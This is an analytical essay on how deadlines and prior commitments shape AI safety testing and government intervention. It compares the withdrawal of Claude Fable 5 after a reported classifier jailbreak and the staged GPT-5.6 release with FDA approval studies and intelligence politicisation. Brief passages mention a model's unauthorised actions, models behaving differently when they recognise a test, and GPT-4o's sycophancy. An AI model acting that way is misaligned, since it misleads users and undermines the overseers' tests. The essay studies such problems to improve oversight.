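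Amazon's report partly informed the government's decision on 12 June and partly served to justify it. The government would probably not have acted that day without Jassy's call. But some officials already wanted controls, and they took only about a day to conclude that the report was sufficient evidence.

### Eighteen days of review

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed, from the company's side. Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

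This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique was, because a technique that gets past the classifier for an easy flaw might also work for a hard one. Anthropic says it exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not wholly independent, but her assessment agrees with the company's tests.

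Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, that is evidence against the claim that Fable was too dangerous to leave on sale.

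Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It would take into account how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, and how easy it is to find and use. Such a scale would have been useful on 11 June, when officials and Anthropic agreed that a jailbreak existed but disagreed about whether it mattered.

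The government's standard seems to have shifted during the talks. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible. The officials later settled for a fix to one known bypass technique and a set of promises. That may have been a sensible compromise, but it suggests that they had not agreed which safeguards would be sufficient when they ordered the withdrawal.

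A political position can commit an assessor much as a launch date commits a company. Before CAISI's parent department lifted the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signed the order, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, had publicly called the problem serious. A finding that the first version of Fable had been safe enough would have embarrassed both of them. The new classifier allowed the government to restore the model without conceding that. This is an inference from the incentives, and the reversal within 18 days shows that the commitment was far from absolute. But it is a reason to give the government's verdict less weight than one from testers whose superiors had not already taken a side.

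### GPT-5.6

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, so the concern was apparently hacking.

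OpenAI launched the preview two days later. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and had told officials which partners were taking part. Altman had described a larger role for the government, in which it approved each partner. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes him publicly calling the limited preview "bad news" and saying OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

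The government's review came early enough to affect the release, because the public did not yet have the model and no official had publicly called it unsafe. But neither the government nor OpenAI has named a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, a fault that anyone found, or a change that OpenAI made during those 12 days. METR's inconclusive tests of GPT-5.6 Sol might have been a reason for caution, but no public evidence connects them to the government's request. Altman said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could, so he was treating only the timing as undecided.

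A staggered release can still be useful if the decision to release is already settled. Partners who receive a model early can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers get the model, and the executive order gives this as a purpose of early access. If that was the aim, the staggered release of GPT-5.6 could achieve it even if the government found nothing wrong with the model, provided that the government chose the right partners and gave them enough time. Outsiders have no way to check either condition.

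### The cost of acting late

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access on a Friday night without warning, and businesses that had built Fable into their work had to switch to a weaker model. Subscribers had been promised two weeks of Fable at no extra cost but got less than four days before the withdrawal. After it returned, they got another week, with capped use. Glasswing members also lost Mythos 5, but they could presumably go back to the earlier Mythos Preview because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

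The withdrawal came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had just raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and had filed paperwork to list its shares. Customers who have seen a model disappear overnight have reason to keep a rival's product in reserve. The withdrawal probably also hurt the standing of other American models abroad, since foreign customers learned that the US government could cut them off.

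Intervening after launch was worse than intervening before it, whether or not the danger was real. If officials had raised their concerns before launch and the same 18 days of work had followed, Anthropic would have released Fable on about 27 June. The public would have gone without it for roughly as long as it did, but nobody would have lost a tool they were already relying on. If the danger was real, attackers would also not have had three days to exploit it.

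Officials could not have raised Amazon's finding before the release, because Amazon made it afterward. But the government was testing the safeguards in the weeks before launch. During that time, officials could have asked for Amazon or another outsider to have more time to examine the model, and could have agreed with Anthropic on how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify a withdrawal.

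The GPT-5.6 case shows that an earlier government request can be much less disruptive. OpenAI missed its planned launch and the public waited at least 12 days, but nobody lost existing access, and some partners had the model throughout. Still, the request reached OpenAI's staff only two days before the planned launch. With a few weeks' notice, the company could have planned a staged release from the start, perhaps without delaying the public launch.

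### Speed and licensing

The administration argues that it had to act quickly and had tried persuasion first. Sacks wrote that officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted an explanation from the government's side that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

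If officials believed that strangers could now use Mythos-level hacking skills, waiting weeks for a full review before acting would have been reckless. A short suspension while specialists checked the report would have been defensible. Keeping the controls in force for 18 days is harder to defend, because Anthropic had tested other models on the first day to check the central claim that the jailbreak gave unusual abilities.

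Critics see a licensing system that Trump had said he would not create. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to much of Trump's agenda, accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, but he objects that the president now decides the standards, the early customers and the release dates without published rules or authority from Congress. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had created the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after release. It adds that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the government was acting out of concern for safety or hostility to the company. That spring the Pentagon had labelled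 Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. A White House official said the two matters were unrelated.

The restrictions on OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, suggest that the policy was not motivated only by a grudge. They also support the charge that the government is licensing releases. OpenAI agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best product. In July a White House official denied the charge, telling CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Yet Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

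The legal basis for the June letter is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write export law for models that people use over the internet. No court had to rule on it because Anthropic complied and the government then lifted the controls.

The closest thing to a public criterion was an anonymous official's statement to Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration until the government's own defences were strong enough. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to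 release information about it. By December, the government appeared to have published neither the NSA's view of Amazon's report nor CAISI's results on Fable, and it had not explained why GPT-5.6 was safe to release on 8 July but not on 26 June.

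## Measured effects of deadlines and prior commitment on judgement

Single cases cannot show how much timing mattered, because nobody can rerun the GPT-4o launch with three months of testing or the Iraq estimate without an upcoming vote. Better evidence comes from research on drug regulators, who have made hundreds of similar decisions, many of them just before a deadline, and from psychology experiments in which people take a position either before or after thinking it through.

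### Drug approvals and the review clock

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For the two decades before 1992, the agency's reviewers had no time limit, and critics complained they were too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge manufacturers fees, which paid for more staff, in return for faster decisions. The target was 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that offers a significant improvement or treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy. Congress cut the standard target to 10 months in 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadline. But the agency had promised to decide 90% of cases on time, and it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if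 it failed.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with data covering a longer period.

They first checked whether the deadlines had changed when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting, relative to a baseline. The figures for standard drugs show the peak moving with the deadline:

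| Deadline in force | Relative chance of approval in month 10 | Relative chance of approval in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| 10 months | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The second peak is less clear than the first, since the difference between 7.8 and 3.8 could be due to chance. Still, approvals in the tenth month became much more common once that month was the deadline, and before 1992 approvals did not cluster at either point.

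Carpenter and his co-authors then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of existing treatments and the manufacturer's experience. The ranges in this table are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Later problem | Odds ratio, near-deadline approvals against others | Approximate 95% range |
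|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Manufacturer discontinues a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean that about 12% of the near-deadline drugs were too. The range around that ratio is consistent with anything from 3% to 40%. Withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs can change the estimate substantially, and 6.9 is not a reliable measure of how much damage a deadline does.

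The study also suggests how a deadline might cause harm. Reviewers settle a drug's label, including its doses and warnings, near the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and were rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. A reviewer might therefore correctly approve a drug but miss a warning that doctors needed.

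### The FDA's objections and later studies

One problem was deciding which approvals counted as near the deadline. In 2008 the FDA published its own list of withdrawn drugs, sorted by whether they had been approved in the deadline months. The list includes the painkiller Bextra, which the agency approved exactly ten months after receiving the application and which left the market in April 2005. There were so few withdrawals that reclassifying even two or three drugs could change the result.

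In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 study's data contained clear errors and that the study had left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After cleaning the data and adding those variables, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

Several FDA officials then ran a separate analysis, using an internal database to study 219 drugs (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*). By July 2016, 11 of the drugs had been withdrawn and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The timing of the approval within the review predicted neither outcome. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning, but according to RAPS, the officials explained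 that doctors accept more risk in drugs for serious conditions.

The officials knew the data better than anyone outside the agency, but they were also defending its record. Their null result on withdrawals is not very informative, because there were only 11. If half the drugs had been approved near a deadline and this doubled the risk of withdrawal, the expected split would be about seven withdrawals to four. Even if deadlines had no effect, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur 27% of the time. The result for the 30 boxed warnings is stronger evidence against Carpenter's estimate.

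A third group, Downing and colleagues, studied the question in 2017. According to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they counted 123 safety events, which included withdrawals, boxed warnings and less serious safety communications. Near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of these events that other approvals had, with a range of 1.19 to 3.05. This is probably the most useful single estimate, since it rests on more events and comes from neither side of the original dispute. It is much smaller than the odds ratios from 2012, though it covers a broader set of problems.

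Other researchers have compared drugs from before and after the 1992 law. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. A later study, reported by FDAnews, put the chance of a black-box warning or safety withdrawal at 26.7% after the law and 21.2% before. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of deadlines, because the same law gave the FDA money for more reviewers. Extra staff could have improved most reviews while the rush before the deadline made some worse.

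### Why bunching is not proof

The peak in approvals is good evidence that deadlines affect the timing of regulators' decisions. Their effect on the quality of those decisions is harder to show, because the FDA does not choose at random which drugs to approve in the last two months before a deadline.

Suppose 50 simple drugs each have a 5% chance of a serious problem, and 50 difficult ones each have a 15% chance. If reviewers finish the simple drugs in seven months and the difficult ones just before a ten-month deadline, the near-deadline group will on average have three times as many problems, even if every review was excellent. Something like this does seem to happen. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety problems among drugs approved in under 200 days, and KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* relays their suggestion that some applications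 contain clearer evidence.

Carpenter's group tried to address this by matching near-deadline drugs to similar ones approved at other times, and by comparing them with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. The results held up, but researchers can match drugs only on what the records contain, and the records don't include a reviewer's private sense that an application is troublesome.

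Calendar dates offer another way around the problem, since there is no particular reason for a difficult drug's review to finish just before a holiday. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia. No formal target explains this pattern. The FDA, for example, reports its output for a year ending in September.

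Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported side effects, including more hospitalisations and deaths. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and manufacturers did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. Reported side effects are a rough measure, because widely used drugs attract more reports. Even so, this study makes it less likely that the difficulty of the drugs explains the whole effect. On balance, the evidence suggests that rushing does some harm, though how much is uncertain.

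Cohen and colleagues accept that a hurried approval could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious. They also had no data on the patients whom earlier approval helped, so their findings do not show that deadlines are a mistake.

### From drug reviewers to AI testers

FDA reviewers have legal power that AI testers lack, because a drug can't be sold until the agency approves it. A reviewer with doubts can meet the deadline by rejecting the application, which returns the work to the manufacturer. OpenAI's testers in May 2024 could only advise, and the launch was going ahead unless someone stopped it. If haste leads to mistakes even where reviewers can refuse approval, it would probably do so at an AI company too, though this is an inference from the incentives and no one has measured it.

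The size of the effect does not carry over from drug reviews to AI tests. A drug review lasts months and builds on years of clinical trials, whereas an AI test may last a week and has no comparable body of evidence. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the median time from a drug's approval to its first safety event was 4.2 years. Most AI models are replaced before then. It would be very difficult to assemble 337 comparable AI releases and follow them for that long.

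Two narrower findings seem to apply better to AI releases. The December surges suggest that a date can hurry people even when no rule or penalty is attached to it, so a company's internal launch date might do the same before the company announces it. The drug studies also give reason to look closely at the work done last. For drugs this is the label, and for AI models it is often repairing a safeguard and checking that the repair works. The UK institute could not complete that check for GPT-5.5.

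### Thinking before and after taking a stand

A deadline limits the time for judgement, but a commitment may change how people use that time. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested this on 325 students, asking for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty.

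Some students believed that their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of these students were told that the other participant was liberal, some that the participant was conservative, and some nothing about the participant's views. Everyone knew from the start which of these applied to them. The experimenters had half the students write down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and had the other half mark their position first.

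Trained coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which measures how far a person recognises different sides of a question and connects them. Someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric would score 1. Someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person would score 3. The score does not depend on which opinion the person holds.

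| Whom the students expected to answer to | Thoughts first | Position first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Students who expected to be questioned by a stranger thought more broadly if they had not yet taken a position, apparently trying to anticipate objections. If they had already taken one, they thought more narrowly and produced reasons why they were right. Anonymous students scored about the same whether or not they had taken a position, so the narrowing depended on both taking a position and expecting to defend it.

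The students who wrote their thoughts first also moved towards the views of a known audience. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged about 5.5 when they expected to meet a liberal and 4.4 when they expected a conservative, compared with 4.8 for the anonymous group. Students who marked their position at once hardly moved. Extra time to think was therefore not always an advantage, because it also gave students who knew their listener's views time to move towards them.

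The differences are modest. Even the best group averaged only about 2 out of 7, and each of the eight combinations had roughly 40 students. The experiment measured what students wrote down, not whether they made better decisions or would have changed their minds if shown new evidence. Some of the committed students may have seen the other side and just been rehearsing for the conversation.

Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes an experiment by Tetlock that used evidence from a murder trial. Accountability made people weigh the evidence more carefully only if they knew before seeing it that they would be held accountable. A 1979 business simulation by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues summarise, is closer to a company's situation. Managers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

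Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider literature in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their answer. It also helps if people don't know what the audience thinks. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that people sometimes move towards an audience's view without noticing, and that some "snap back" once the audience has gone.

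### How far the experiments apply to a release decision

Students discussing the death penalty had no money or career at stake, and no measurement could prove them wrong. AI testers have scores and other results that don't depend on what anyone said beforehand, such as whether a model broke into a simulated network. This should leave less room for defensive thinking. The experiments are most relevant to the decisions people still have to make about whether a test was hard enough, whether a failure was a fluke and whether a safeguard is adequate.

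The experiments also suggest different risks for different people in the same company. An executive who has publicly called a model safe resembles the students who took a position first and then had to defend it. A tester who has said nothing yet, but knows that the executive wants to launch, is more like a student preparing to meet a known liberal or conservative. The executive would tend to look for reasons to dismiss a bad result, and the tester might describe it more mildly without intending to. The experiments don't show whether the much higher stakes in a company would strengthen both tendencies or make people more careful because a mistake would be so serious.

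If the effect does carry over, commitment is more harmful than in the worked example of a test's value. In that example, commitment only increased the loss from holding back, and the chance of detecting a danger stayed the same. People who are defending a launch may also be less likely to recognise a danger when the tests reveal one.

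## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the government assessments with the AI releases. "Unknown" means that no public source gives the answer. The sixth column is a judgement about what decision-makers would have done, and reasonable people could disagree about some of its entries.

| Case | Commitment | Start of assessment | Time available | Who asked | Could a bad result have changed the decision? | Outcome |
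|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia draft, 1970 | Unknown; Nixon was threatening the bases by 21 April | By 7 April | 13 days from Helms receiving the draft to the invasion | Helms | Probably not the invasion; perhaps its length and aims | Helms withheld the draft; troops went in |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | Public by 26 August | By 12 September | 19 days | Senators | Very unlikely at the White House; unlikely in Congress | Congress authorised force |
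| Gang memo, February 2025 | Unknown; Trump signed the proclamation on 14 March | Late January or February | Up to about a month | White House | In principle | Trump contradicted the findings |
| Gang memo, April 2025 | Proclamation already public | 24 March | Two weeks | Joe Kent | Unlikely | Analysts kept their main finding; two officials lost their posts |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Date set before the final tests | Early March; final tests just before launch | One week for the final tests | OpenAI | Yes, an earlier version was ready | Launched on the chosen date |
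| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No announced date | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI | Yes | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Unknown | Before launch, according to the companies | Unknown | Google; xAI | Unknown | Released; reports 22 and 42 days later |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Only an extreme result | Released without results of its own |
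| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Unknown | By 2 April | Six working days for one outside tester | OpenAI | Yes, the date or the first customers | Safeguards repaired; released before the British recheck |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | On sale from 9 June; government controls from 12 June | 11 June, for Amazon's report | About a day before the controls, 18 days after | US government | Yes | Withdrawn, then restored with a new classifier |
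| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Open launch planned for late June | Unknown | At least 12 days | US government | Unknown, beyond the date | Limited preview, then broad release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | No public date | By early August | 27 days from warning to launch | OpenAI | Yes, the date and terms | Released later with more safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Ten working days for METR, none for the UK institute | Anthropic | Probably only the safeguards | Released |
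| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Internal plan for October | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI | Yes | Cancelled |

Most of the unknowns concern the AI cases, and many are in the commitment column. In the government cases, Senate inquiries and leaked emails eventually revealed when the main steps happened. For most AI models, outsiders know when the company launched the model but not when it decided to launch, so they can't tell whether the tests came too late to affect that decision.

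More time did not reliably help. The White House had the first gang memo 16 days before the proclamation and ignored it, and the agencies had argued over Iraq's aluminium tubes for 17 months without settling the dispute. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky's explanation that time improves an inquiry where knowledge is the goal, but in most organisations it lets other aims prevail, such as protecting established doctrine or keeping the peace between departments.

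Even an assessment that someone requested may go unused. The White House requested the first gang memo, and senators requested the Iraq estimate, which few of them seem to have read in full.

### Who has to prove the case

Once an organization has committed to a decision, the people who want to stop it usually have to supply the evidence. OpenAI's experts thought the 2025 update to GPT-4o felt wrong but had no score to support this, while those who wanted to launch had favourable user data. In early 2003, when inspectors found Iraq's explanation of the tubes consistent with the evidence, CIA analysts replied that Iraq was fooling the inspectors, an argument that would let them treat even an innocent finding as a sign of guilt.

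The burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to reverse the decision-maker's position, whether that position is to go ahead or to stop. This would explain the case of Claude Fable 5, which otherwise seems to contradict the pattern. US officials forced the model off the market about a day after hearing of one jailbreak, and at first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling the model, had to prove its case after the government had publicly committed itself to the withdrawal.

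GPT-6 Astra is a better counterexample. OpenAI wanted to release the model, yet it tightened its controls because Astra might be Critical. Its policy already required adequate safeguards for such a model, so the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to launch, and nobody had to prove first that Astra was dangerous.

### How doubts disappear from summaries

The public paper on Iraq left out many of the doubts in the classified estimate. Jay Rockefeller, the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Officials said they had removed phrases such as "we judge" purely for style, but that does not explain why someone added a claim that Iraq might use biological weapons against the US homeland. George Tenet and the official who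 oversaw the estimate could not say who had added it.

The estimate's own summary had already left out some of the doubts. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a State Department analyst regretted that the key judgements did not better reflect "what was in the back of the book", since many readers go no further. A CIA analyst disputed the statement that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry "primarily" for weapons. She and her colleagues thought the weapons programme had benefited from the rebuilding but was not the reason for it.

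OpenAI's launch statement on GPT-4o's risks was shorter still and gave no ratings by category.

In the gang memo of April 2025, by contrast, the analysts wrote that Venezuela's leaders "probably sometimes" tolerated the gang. CSIS calls this an extraordinary phrase for an intelligence assessment because it conveys so much uncertainty. The analysts also explained the FBI's dissent at length. CSIS says the agencies learned to encourage dissent after the failures over 9/11 and Iraq. It also helped that the intelligence director's office released the memo itself, with some passages blacked out, instead of a separate version for the public.

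Readers can still overlook doubts that a document contains. Kent was happy with the April memo even though it contradicted the president. He and officials who agreed with him had focused on the section about the FBI's dissent, according to Barnes, Haberman and Savage in *Trump appointee pressed analyst to redo intelligence on Venezuelan gang*.

### Safeguards change more often than dates

Bad findings led OpenAI to restrict GPT-4o's voices, repair GPT-5.5's filters and add monitors to Astra, and led Anthropic to train a new classifier for Fable. Far fewer findings changed a launch date, probably because a company can usually add a safeguard without giving up the revenue from the release. Similarly, before the Iraq war, Colin Powell toned down parts of his speech to the United Nations, but the invasion went ahead.

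GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception because OpenAI cancelled its release over faults that are hard to contain with filters. GPT-5.6 is also an exception, because its public launch was delayed although nobody has named a fault in the model. A delay alone is therefore poor evidence that a test found a problem.

### What assessors learn

Assessors notice which findings their superiors welcome. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Joshua Rovner, 2008) cites the memoir of George Allen, an American intelligence official during the Vietnam War. Allen wrote that in the early 1960s, military analysts had to produce "Headway Reports" that conveyed only signs of progress. The analysts understood that their careers depended on complying.

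Analysts could draw a similar lesson from the dismissals of 2025, although an official denied to Barnes and colleagues that the gang memo prompted them. According to Lawfare, the CIA under John Ratcliffe also reopened a decade-old assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. An analyst could conclude that an unwelcome judgement remains a risk for years after publication.

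But some assessors have resisted pressure or refused to give easy reassurance. The National Intelligence Council restated its main finding after Kent's email. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK AI Security Institute reported the unauthorised actions of Anthropic's model. All three were organisationally separate from the people whose decision or product they assessed, though the council's leaders were still dismissed. Employees who gave way to pressure inside a company would be much harder to detect, so these public examples may make assessors look braver than they usually are.

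### When leaders ignore analysts and when they press them

Leaders can usually ignore an unwelcome assessment, but Rovner argues that they sometimes risk a scandal by trying to change one because they need the analysts' public support. This happens when a leader has publicly committed to a controversial policy and faces a "critical constituency", Rovner's term for a domestic group that can damage the policy or the leader's career. Intelligence agencies are persuasive allies because people assume they know secrets. But their assessments are normally full of caveats, which the leader has a reason to want removed.

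Rovner compares two episodes from Lyndon Johnson's presidency. In 1964 analysts challenged the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would follow. Johnson's administration ignored the analysts. He had avoided firm commitments on Vietnam and faced little organised opposition. By 1967 he had committed to a war of attrition and faced an antiwar movement and a worried Congress. When the CIA estimated that the enemy was much larger than the military thought, the White House made the agency accept the military's figure. The data were ambiguous, and both sides had plausible rules for whom to count.

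The events around the gang memo followed the same sequence within two months. The White House disregarded the February findings while it had no public position to defend. Then Trump issued the proclamation, a judge halted the deportations and The New York Times revealed the findings. Kent wrote his first email four days after the article. No public evidence shows that the White House told him to write it, but the timing is what Rovner's theory predicts.

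His theory is about governments, but it may also explain why the complaints about GPT-4o concerned haste rather than altered results. In May 2024 no outside group had the power to stop the launch, so OpenAI's leaders had little need for a public endorsement from their testers.

Rovner's evidence shows when leaders press analysts better than it shows how often they do. Leaders interfered in five of the six cases he examined. His theory is also hard to refute on Iraq. Rovner (2012) blames the flawed estimates on policy pressure, while the Senate committee found no evidence that officials tried to make analysts change their judgements. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that three Democratic senators counted officials' earlier public statements as pressure. Rovner also counts tacit signals about the desired answer. That is realistic, but by this standard almost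 any leader who takes a public position puts some pressure on analysts.

Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence analysis, has a simpler explanation for why governments ignore assessments. Policymakers assess a problem themselves while deciding what to do about it, so the analysts' paper duplicates their work. They gain little from a paper that matches their own reading, and they prefer that reading to a paper that contradicts it. On this view, even a timely, independent assessment will often have no effect, as happened with the first gang memo.

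Marrin's argument applies less well to tests of AI abilities. An executive can't tell from experience whether a new model can combine several unknown flaws into an attack on a browser, so the test gives the executive new information. The argument applies better to judgements about behaviour and acceptable risk, on which executives have their own opinions. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, its leaders also had user ratings as evidence, and gave them more weight than their experts' unease.

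Betts blames leaders for most major failures, because they often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also argues that analysis and decision influence each other, so leaders' views can shape an assessment while analysts are still writing it. He doubts the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or reorganising agencies, because many create new problems. The GPT-4o update fits his account. The Iraq estimate fits only partly, because the analysts were wrong about the weapons. The testing of AI models also fits only partly, because a tester with a few days and a limited connection may have no correct warning to give.

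### Limits of the comparison

Intelligence analysts were judging an adversary who hid things from them. They could not rerun Iraq's behaviour under different conditions, and extra months might have brought them little new evidence. A developer owns its model, can copy it and can repeat a test as often as it likes. A late assessment is therefore harder to excuse in AI, because earlier access would almost certainly produce more data. But being able to measure something doesn't guarantee agreement about it, since the agencies knew the size of the tubes and still failed to settle what they were for.

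AI testers also face some of the analysts' difficulties. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and repeating a test can be dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic, after disclosing breaches of its own on 30 July, said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems.

A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can undo an invasion. Suppose a model would cause 600 units of harm, spread evenly over a year, and a tester discovers the problem a month after launch. Withdrawing the model then would still prevent 550 units. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, people could keep running their own copies and withdrawal would prevent much less. Withdrawal would also prevent little if most of the harm came from a single attack in the first week. Late testing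 is therefore most useful for hosted models whose faults cause gradual harm, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

Analysts and AI testers also have different relationships with decision-makers. The CIA works for the president, but Congress reads some of its work and has its own vote. A company's testers usually report to the executives who will launch the model, and no second institution has to agree. Rovner summarises Marrin's earlier proposal that analysts close to policymakers tend to produce useful but biased work, while distant analysts are more objective but less influential. Testers inside a company are not always compliant, since OpenAI's own staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Outside testers are not necessarily independent, because they rely on developers for access.

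Finally, AI companies release models every few weeks or months, so a result that comes too late for one model may help with the next. British findings about Mythos 5 informed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy after its mistake. But a company may not learn from one release to the next. In the article the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI's representative recalled that after the week spent testing GPT-4o, the team said, "Let's not do it again." A year later, some testers had less than a week to test o3.

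When decisions come in a series, a false alarm can also make later warnings less credible. Betts describes how David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff in 1973, lost credibility after events in May proved him wrong. In October he was right, but he could no longer win the argument against the intelligence officers. An AI tester who calls for a delay over a harmless fault may likewise find it harder to get a delay the next time.

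### The cases nobody hears about

These cases became known mainly through leaks, official inquiries, visible failures and companies' own announcements, so they are not a representative sample. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2008), a politics blog, discusses the same problem in its review of a later book by Betts. If the police had arrested the 9/11 hijackers months before the attacks, most people would never have noted the arrests as an intelligence success. Similarly, an AI developer that finds and fixes a fault in an early checkpoint may never mention it, and a company may have cancelled other models without anyone reporting it.

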